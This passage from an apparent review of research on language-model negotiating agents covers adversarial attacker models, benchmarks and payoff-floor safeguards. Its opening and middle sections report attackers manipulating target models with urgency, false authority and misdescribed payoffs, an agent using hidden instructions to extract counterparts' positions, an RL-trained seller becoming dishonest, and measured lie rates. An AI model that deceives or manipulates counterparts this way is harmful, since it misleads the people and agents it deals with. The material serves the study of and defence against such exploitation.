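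The results were similar in the other games. In bilateral trade, five of the six models lost money on average. In the public project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the entire 100 every time for a project worth 70 to it. In the auction, the attacker won the item against the same model for less than 1 on average. GPT-OSS-120B's payoff was 0, which is no worse than not bidding, so a payoff floor would have prevented the losses in the first three games but not this missed opportunity.

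Few of the attacker's messages looked like a conventional security attack. The attacker used urgency, misleading opening demands, invented procedures and false claims of authority, and in some messages misdescribed how the game calculated payoffs. In ultimatum bargaining, a target could have avoided every loss, without having to judge correctly who was lying, by comparing the share it would actually receive with 30.

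Wang and colleagues then collected the negotiations in which a target model had accepted a loss (or, in the auction, had let the attacker win at a very low price). They had the model write a short list of general rules from these records, then added the rules to its instructions. With the rules, every model's average in ultimatum bargaining became positive, as the last column of the table shows, but stayed below half of the 20 that an equal split would give. An agent that refused everything would average 0.

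These results come from the same attacker that produced the failures, so an attacker with further training might do better, as happened with KataGo. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the improved agents still do well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, though some needed more rounds of repair. The attacker's advantage also depends on practice against a fixed target. A seller that meets a purchasing agent once can't practise on that agent, but it may be able to rent the same model and practise on that.

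Reinforcement learning can produce a similar counterpart. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a seller, then paired it with an untrained copy as the buyer. With one of the two training methods, the average price exceeded the item's value to the buyer. The trained seller also became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded dishonesty. An unfamiliar counterpart might therefore mislead an agent even if the counterpart's developer never intended it to.

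### Unusual arguments

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Microsoft researchers Huang, Payne and colleagues tested persuasion that a human seller would probably dismiss. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about a dozen bargaining tactics, many of them absurd. GPT-5 then used these tactics as a buyer of coffee beans. Each bean was worth 8 to the buyer and 4 to the seller, so a seller that accepted less than 4 took a loss.

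| Seller | Negotiations in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

Without the tactics, GPT-5 took no losses in 1,000 negotiations with itself. If its loss rate had still been 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses would have been less than 1%, so the tactics probably raised the loss rate.

The models resisted familiar methods such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues attribute this resistance to how often these methods appear in training data. Yet false authority worked in *Profit is the Red Team*, probably because the search there kept whichever wording succeeded against a particular model.

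A loss rate of 0.5% is an average over thousands of tactics, most of which fail, so it applies to a buyer that picks tactics at random. A security strategy guards against a buyer that finds a successful tactic and reuses it. Such a buyer would win far more often than once in 200 attempts.

### Whether knowing the counterpart helps

An agent that keeps to its limit still has to decide what to offer, which maximin doesn't determine. The usual advice is to work out what the other side wants. TERMS-Bench can test how much this helps because the evaluator knows the simulated counterpart's limit, how urgently it needs a deal, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

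The counterparts belong to six families. Four combine two settings, which determine whether a counterpart's prices depend mainly on its hidden characteristics or on what the agent has just done, and whether its messages give real clues to its stance. The other two families are stress tests, one with noisy prices and the other with hard bargaining and pressure.

Zhang and colleagues compared the models with three simple programs that ignore the counterpart's character. With each offer, the first program concedes 1% of the remaining distance to its own limit, the second 10% and the third 30%. The table gives results for negotiations in which a deal was possible.

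| Agent | Share of the surplus earned | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 52% |
| Fixed concession of 30% | 39% | 99.9% |
| Fixed concession of 10% | 29% | 95% |
| Fixed concession of 1% | 27% | 92% |

The other seven models (Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4) earned between 53% and 64%. None of the fixed programs broke its limit, but the best of them earned little more than half as much as Claude Opus 4.6. In a commercial test with 192 scenarios, Opus earned $68,592 and the best fixed program earned $48,776.

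This advantage doesn't seem to come from accurate prediction. The models stated their beliefs about the counterpart in every round, and no leading model's beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds. All 13 models earned 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the counterpart's messages gave real clues. The messages never affected the simulator's prices. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

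Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents better information. They calculated the gap between each agent's payoff and that of a near-optimal policy for this simulator. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probability of each counterpart type, it closed only 1% of the gap. When they told it the actual type, it slightly outperformed the near-optimal policy. GPT-4o-mini improved very little even with the actual type. Opus could evidently use a definite fact but not a list of probabilities, which is usually the most an agent has when it meets a stranger.

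Information about the other side helped even less when both sides were language models. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date, and the two sides valued them differently. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. In the table, 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of an agent's ideal contract.

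| Who received the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069, which is more than three times the standard error. The seller lost 0.044, but this is less than twice the standard error and could be chance. Nothing suggests that the list helped the seller.

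As the negotiation went on, the sellers more often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but they then offered the buyer those things without asking for enough in return. Final prices differed by no more than about $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and deals where the buyer did. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much each side cared about price.

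Cosentino and colleagues tried to improve how agents negotiate by requiring each one to state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in exchange. For informed agents, the requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and didn't make the resulting deals more efficient.

*Used Car Salesbots?* found an even clearer reversal. In tests where only one side knew the other's price limit, the uninformed side took most of the surplus in all five models, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side should. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of identical models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round both sides named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least the seller's.

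| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Not knowing the other side's limit can help a negotiator. Suppose a seller won't take less than $1.80 for a kilogram of rice, but the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer may open at $1.20, whereas a buyer that knew the limit would see that the seller couldn't accept this and start higher. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides were fully informed. They later conceded more than fully informed agents but still finished ahead.

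Informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more than uninformed agents, even though they often misled the other side about their own limits. With GPT-5.2, removing the written messages halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but hardly changed the uninformed seller's, so most of the advantage came from the price offers.

Claude Opus 4.7 appears in both this study and TERMS-Bench, with opposite results. In TERMS-Bench it gained a lot from knowing the simulator's type, which includes its limit, but in this study it did not gain from knowing the limit of a copy of itself. TERMS-Bench ran models at their highest reasoning setting where one existed, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues left extended reasoning off for the Claude models. Reasoning settings can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did reason at length and showed the same reversal. The difference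 between the counterparts seems more important. The simulator moves towards its own limit by a fixed rule, so an agent that knows the limit can hold out for it. An uninformed language model starts with an extreme demand, and the informed agent then tends to settle.

More elaborate modelling helped some agents reach better joint outcomes. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues gave agents an extra component that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. In a job negotiation with several terms, the component raised the total gain of paired Claude Opus 4.5 agents from 80% to 90% of the possible maximum. Pairs of MBA students averaged 87%. GPT-5 already reached 96% without the component and did not improve detectably with it. These figures measure the pair's combined gain, so they don't show whether modelling helps one agent do better at a stranger's expense.

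Agents also have reason to distrust what a counterpart says about itself. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI's models lied much less.

### The cost of holding out

An agent that demands good terms risks losing the deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied this through a competition at MIT. They invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

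Warm agents reached more deals than colder agents but claimed less of the value per deal. In the rental and job negotiations, their higher deal rate more than made up for the smaller share. Dominant agents claimed more per deal. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that in a later version of the study, which covered more than 180,000 negotiations, aggressive agents were also more likely to finish without an agreement.

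An agent's value to its owner is its deal rate multiplied by its average gain per deal. In the widget trade, where there is 50 to divide, an agent that gains 30 per deal but closes only half its negotiations averages 15, while one that gains 22 per deal and closes 80% averages 17.6. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, points out in Walsh's article that the balance changes if the other side has poor alternatives, because it will then keep negotiating even with an unpleasant agent.

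An agent can be friendly and still keep a strict limit, and hostility doesn't prevent it from accepting a loss. The overall winner of the competition reasoned through its goals, price range and walk-away point before negotiating, and protected these plans from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden instructions to make its counterparts reveal their positions. It left one of the worst impressions in the competition, which would matter if the agents met again.

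These are correlations between instructions and results, and the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also the model that earned less than all three fixed programs in TERMS-Bench.

Rigid agents can still do well against models that concede. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They tested nine language-model variants along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and some hand-written strategies. They treated each agent as a single strategy in a larger game, in which a developer chooses which agent to send, and looked for that game's equilibria.

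A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and offered the best balance of total payoff and fairness. Tough's success depends on the counterpart giving way, like driving straight in the game of Chicken. Two Tough agents could refuse each other's demands and both end up with nothing, so rigidity alone doesn't make Tough a maximin strategy.

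Many language models concede to their counterparts. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons with human players and finds that language models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people are. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* reports that such models concede too much and are vulnerable to extreme opening offers.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), published by Google DeepMind, shows what an agent can earn by combining a floor with prediction. In the experiment, groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Each player could propose three trades. The researchers compared 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian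 agent. The Bayesian agent uses a form of type-based prediction, where the types are the other players' possible values. It assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, and it rules out values that don't fit their responses.

The Bayesian agent never proposes or accepts a trade that makes it worse off, so it never falls below its floor. Groups of Bayesian agents obtained between 74% and 80% of the largest possible total gain. Groups of people and of GPT-4o obtained between 54% and 69%, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. Other players often rejected the Bayesian agent's demanding proposals, but a rejection only used up one of its turns.

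The language models made generous offers, some of which would have left them worse off. GPT-4o also tended to trade too early. A trade that keeps an agent above its floor can still be a poor choice if it rules out a better one later. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a player accepts a trade worth $1.80 and then can't take one worth $2.00 on the next turn because the necessary chips are gone.

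It is unclear how the Bayesian agent would fare against strangers, because each type played only with its own kind. The agent assumes that its counterpart will accept every profitable trade, which was true of its copies. People may reject a trade that benefits them if it seems unfair. The agent would then conclude that the trade was not profitable for them, rule out their true values and base its later offers on the wrong ones. Qian and colleagues warn that people who recognise a generous agent may start to bargain harder.

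An agent running a business with fixed costs can't guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by walking away from every purchase, because it still pays those costs until its money runs out. In another TERMS-Bench test, agents ran a small business through a series of purchases, with fixed costs in every period and a charge for every round of bargaining. The five strongest models stayed solvent in every session, while Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one session out of four and GPT-4o-mini in half of its sessions. These rates are rough because there were so few sessions.

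Most of the direct evidence on what agents lose by holding out comes from older models. GPT-4o-mini ran the MIT competition, and GPT-4o was the better of the two language models in the chip game. The newest negotiators in the studies discussed here are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of these studies tested the Fable and GPT-6 models that wrote successful Overcooked programs, and those models may bargain better. But progress on ordinary bargaining does not guarantee progress against attackers. GPT-5.2 usually gets about half the surplus when bargaining with a copy of itself, but it lost money to a copy with better instructions.

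Few negotiation benchmarks include a true maximin agent, so how much an agent gives up by playing a security strategy in bargaining remains largely unmeasured. The fixed-concession programs come closest because they never break their limits, but their earnings ranged from 27% to 39% of the surplus, which shows how much earnings depend on choices that maximin leaves open. A useful benchmark would compare a model's score with those of at least two maximin agents: one that takes the first offer above its reservation value and one that commits to a demanding price in advance.

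## Building a payoff floor into a language-model agent

A developer who wants an agent to refuse losing deals can write that rule into its prompt, train the model to resist bad offers, filter the model's replies, or have separate software approve every deal. These methods provide different kinds of protection.

| Method | What it provides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A tendency to refuse losing deals | The model obeying under pressure |
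| Training | A stronger tendency | Counterparts that resemble those in training |
| Choosing among candidate replies | A cap on average estimated risk | Accurate risk scores |
| A check outside the model | A minimum gain on every deal | A correct valuation and a complete list of costs |

### Instructions in the prompt

The buyer's prompt in TERMS-Bench tells the model never to accept a price above its limit and never to reveal that limit. Such instructions work much better for some models than for others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts against copies of themselves, with instructions to reject any deal with a negative expected profit. One side accepted such a deal in 36.2% of the GPT-4o-mini negotiations and 20.0% of the Qwen2.5-14B negotiations. The three strongest models, including GPT-5.2, never accepted one.

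Liang and Xu conclude that instructions are enough to protect the strongest models. That seems too optimistic, because GPT-5.2 also accepted losing deals from the attacker that had practised against it.

Even a counterpart without such practice can make an agent accept losses more often. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) told sellers to calculate their gain before accepting any offer. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 as the seller accepted a loss 2.3% of the time on average across five buyers. The rate was 11.5% when the buyer was OpenAI's o3, which had the same general bargaining instructions as the other buyers.

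### Training against adversaries

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to train resistance into the model itself. Their method, SEPO, uses this reward:

reward = *u* − λ₁*e* − λ₂*c* − λ₃*x*

- *u* is the agent's average payoff against a set of training partners.
- *e* is how much more a set of adversaries earns against the agent than a fair result would give them.
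- *c* is how often the agent joins in harmful coordination, such as bidding low together with a rival in an auction.
- *x* is harm to others, which each game measures differently.

The weights λ determine how much each penalty matters. In negotiation, *x* is the share of negotiations that break down, so this penalty discourages the agent from walking away, which it sometimes must do to maintain a payoff floor. This conflict doesn't arise in the games Arumugam and colleagues used, because every possible deal in them leaves each player at least as well off as having no deal.

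The penalties work only if they differ between attempts. In the training method that SEPO builds on, the model plays the same situation several times, and the training program reinforces what the model did in the attempts with above-average rewards. Suppose two attempts earn 3 and 1, and each receives a penalty of 2. The rewards become 1 and −1, but the first attempt is still 1 above the average and the second 1 below it, so the penalty doesn't change what the model learns. If instead the first attempt receives a penalty of 3 for leaving the agent open to exploitation and the second receives none, the rewards become 0 and 1, and the model learns to prefer the second attempt.

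Arumugam and colleagues write that they calculate *e* separately for each attempt, but their printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all attempts before comparing them, and that penalty would cancel out. Their main results also don't include a model trained for payoff alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalties.

The method was tested on two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. Both were first trained to imitate moves by hand-written strategies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The table gives *e* (lower is better) at each stage of training for Kuhn poker, a zero-sum game with three cards, and for two negotiation games.

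| Model and game | Original model | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Kuhn poker | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, Kuhn poker | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Gemma, negotiation over three kinds of item | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, negotiation over three kinds of item | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Gemma, negotiation over one sum | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Qwen, negotiation over one sum | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

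Imitation made both models easier to exploit in both negotiation games, apparently because they learned to concede too readily. SEPO reversed most of this damage for Gemma in the three-item game and raised its payoff to 10.93, 81% above the original model's 6.04. But the original Gemma still gave adversaries less, and Qwen got worse in the same game. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's score reached zero partway through training and then rose to 0.85 by the end, and the table shows the better version.

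Arumugam and colleagues call *e* exploitability, but it measures losses only to a fixed pool of adversaries, not to the worst possible opponent. The pools for Kuhn poker and the three-item negotiation contain only two adversaries each. One of the poker adversaries always bets. Calling every bet with the middle card works well against it, but loses an extra chip to an opponent that bets only with the highest card. An *e* of zero therefore doesn't show that the agent plays a security strategy. Kuhn poker is small enough to compute the worst case exactly, which would have been a better test.

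### A reward that ignores losses

Training can also weaken a floor by accident. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to bargain over consumer goods. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The outcome reward was the model's share of the available gain if it made a profitable deal, and zero if it made a losing deal or no deal.

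Under this rule, a seller with a cost of 40 that accepts 35 gets the same outcome reward as one that walks away, although it has lost 5. Since closing a deal sometimes brings a reward and walking away never does, the model learns to close. Bergemann and colleagues tested the 8B seller in 400 negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides, against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. The original model accepted a loss 16 times. After imitation it did so once, and after reinforcement learning 26 times. The 14B seller accepted a loss at most once in 400 negotiations at each stage.

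Imitation had also made the models more selective. The 8B model's share of the gain as a buyer against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41% after imitation, then fell to 20% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller closed 97% of profitable deals with GPT-4.1 before imitation, 49% after it, and 99% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for loss-making deals. That would remove the flaw in the reward, but the agent's behavior would still be learned, with no proven limit on losses.

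### Choosing among candidate replies

A developer who can't retrain a model can still control which of its replies the agent sends. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, do this with a small linear programme. The model or another source supplies several candidate replies, and the developer adds a safe fallback, such as a refusal. A scoring program then estimates how much more helpful and how much riskier each reply is than the fallback. Call these differences *M*ᵢ and Δᵢ. The programme chooses a probability πᵢ for each reply to maximise:

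π₁*M*₁ + π₂*M*₂ + … + πₘ*M*ₘ

subject to:

π₁Δ₁ + π₂Δ₂ + … + πₘΔₘ ≤ *T*

The probabilities must add up to one, and *T* is the maximum extra risk the developer will accept. If the solver fails, the agent sends the fallback.

For example, suppose *T* is 0.05 and an agent has these replies:

| Reply | Extra benefit | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decline (fallback) | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious reply | 4 | 0.02 |
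| Bold reply | 10 | 0.10 |

A filter that rejects every reply with a risk above 0.05 would choose the cautious one, for a benefit of 4. The linear programme chooses the bold reply with probability 0.375 and the cautious one otherwise, which gives an average benefit of 6.25 and an average risk of exactly 0.05. Because the cap applies only to the average, the agent sends a reply with twice the permitted risk more than a third of the time.

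Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that the cap still works when errors in the risk scores are limited in size. If every score is within 0.01 of the truth, the developer can lower the cap by 0.02, because the scores for the reply and the fallback may each be off by 0.01. In the example, this reduces the average benefit to 4.75. The proof doesn't apply if the developer has no limit on the errors.

The tests covered questions about safety, truthfulness and harmful requests. One test had 440 unsafe requests with 16 candidate replies each. Using risk scores from a separate safety model, the linear programme selected a safe reply 419 times, compared with 338 for the best fixed threshold. When the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored the replies itself, the method chose harmful ones 41.5% of the time, more often than any of the six alternatives tested.

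The method could in principle enforce a payoff floor. If Δᵢ were the most money that reply *i* could lose compared with declining, *T* would limit the expected loss, as epsilon does in an epsilon-safe strategy. But Nguyen and Tran-Thanh studied only single replies, and in a negotiation a reply that costs nothing now may reveal information the seller uses later.

### Separating offers from conversation

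Software can enforce a price limit only if it can identify what the agent has agreed to. A buyer who writes "I could perhaps see 95 being fair" might be making an offer or just talking. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. Only the first two can create a deal. The bargaining format in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) similarly has separate fields for the decision, price, public message and private reasoning.

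*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a test of how much such structure helps. Pairs of agents divided two goods that they valued differently, with 30 negotiations per condition. In one condition, the agents wrote freely. In another, they had to use a fixed format for offers and acceptances. In a third, they used the fixed format and a program checked each message, returning invalid ones to the sender.

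| Model | Condition | Agreements | Share of possible gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

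(The last two columns cover only negotiations that ended in agreement.)

The checks made results more consistent but hardly changed the average. Part of the improvement in agreements comes from a measurement error. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three free-text negotiations by Llama 3.1 that had apparently failed and found that two had ended in agreement, but the software had not recognised the wording. A commercial system with the same fault might fail to record a purchase.

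These checks don't provide a payoff floor. The bargaining rules that Albayaydh and Zhao print cover things such as turn order, deadlines and whether the proposed shares add up. None compares a deal with either side's reservation value. A neutral program between the two agents could make that comparison only if both sides disclosed their reservation values to it. Each owner can instead run a private check on its own agent.

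### A check outside the model

Take again the buyer that values a widget at 90 and can gain 20 by walking away, because another supplier has offered it for 70. Its owner could install the following check:

1. The owner stores the value of 90 and the walk-away payoff of 20 where the model can't change them.
2. The model submits every offer or acceptance in a fixed format, and free text has no binding force.
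3. The program reads the price and all charges from the binding offer, ignoring the model's description of it.
4. It subtracts the total from 90 and blocks the action if the result is below 20 or any figure is missing.

If the seller asks 68 with no other charges, the gain is 22 and the program approves the deal. If the seller asks 66 plus 6 for delivery, the gain is only 18 and the program blocks the deal, even if the seller has convinced the model that it is a bargain. The program must also check the agent's own offers, because the seller might accept them.

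This ensures a gain of at least 20 on every approved purchase if the figures are right and the seller delivers. The buyer's check is far simpler than certifying a poker strategy, which required searching the whole game tree. The buyer can refuse at any point, so the program only has to examine the final terms.

Checking each commitment before the agent makes it can catch errors that a review of the results would miss. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and 65 and 40 to the others. With Llama 3.1, the bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions, but the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. An agent that bids 100 for an item worth 90 has given up its floor, because it would lose 5 if a rival bid 95. A check that blocks bids above 90 would have prevented this.

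### What the check misses

The most basic weakness is a wrong reservation value. If the program values the widget at 90 but it is worth only 60 to the owner, the program approves a price of 68 and the owner loses 8. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, sellers only had to cover a known cost, while buyers had to estimate their revenue from uncertain demand. Buyers accepted losing contracts in 5.1% of negotiations and sellers in 1.4%. A program that does the buyer's arithmetic correctly still can't correct a bad sales forecast. The value also changes after a purchase. If the owner needs only one widget, a second is worth nothing, but a program that still values it at 90 will approve it.

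A payoff floor can also miss what the agent gives up outside the contract. The offer command in Bergemann and colleagues' system has a field for side offers, such as bonuses or bundles, but the payoff calculation counts only the price. A purchasing agent in such a system could promise the seller a favourable review or a larger order next month, and the offer would still pass a check on the price.

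The check also doesn't keep the limit secret. If a seller learns the buyer can pay 70, it may ask for 69, and the program will approve. Keeping the figure out of the prompt prevents the model from quoting it, but the agent's offers can still reveal it. As buyers in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining room in each round, while o3 gave up only 47%. Flash earned 24% of the available gain, and o3 earned 47%. *Who Should Know What?* includes a verifier that confirms a mutually profitable price exists without disclosing either side's limit.

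Most of what agents lose in negotiation may come from acceptable deals on poor terms. Liang and Xu's agents fell 4.56 percentage points short of the largest possible combined gain. Poor terms in deals that were profitable for both sides accounted for 63% of that shortfall, failed negotiations for 24%, and losing deals for 12%, so blocking every losing deal would recover at most about an eighth of it. These figures don't include what one side loses by overpaying, because a bad price moves money between the two sides without reducing their combined gain.

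A developer can deal with some of these problems by not letting the model choose the price. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026), a formula sets every offer that a freight broker makes to a trucking company, under a fixed ceiling. A language model may put the offers into words, but it doesn't influence the price. The formula doesn't use the trucking company's messages, so persuasion can't change the offers. It covers only the price, and Nguyen and colleagues leave pickup times, waiting charges and payment terms to later work.

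In simulated negotiations with scripted trucking companies, the formula reached agreement 64% of the time and saved 69% of the range between the lowest and highest permitted prices. GPT-OSS 20B, a language model that chose its own prices, reached agreement 70% of the time and saved 64%. Multiplying the two figures gives average savings per negotiation of about 44% for the formula and 45% for the model. The formula's main weakness was with companies that barely moved from their opening price, where it closed 4% of negotiations, compared with 33% for the language model.
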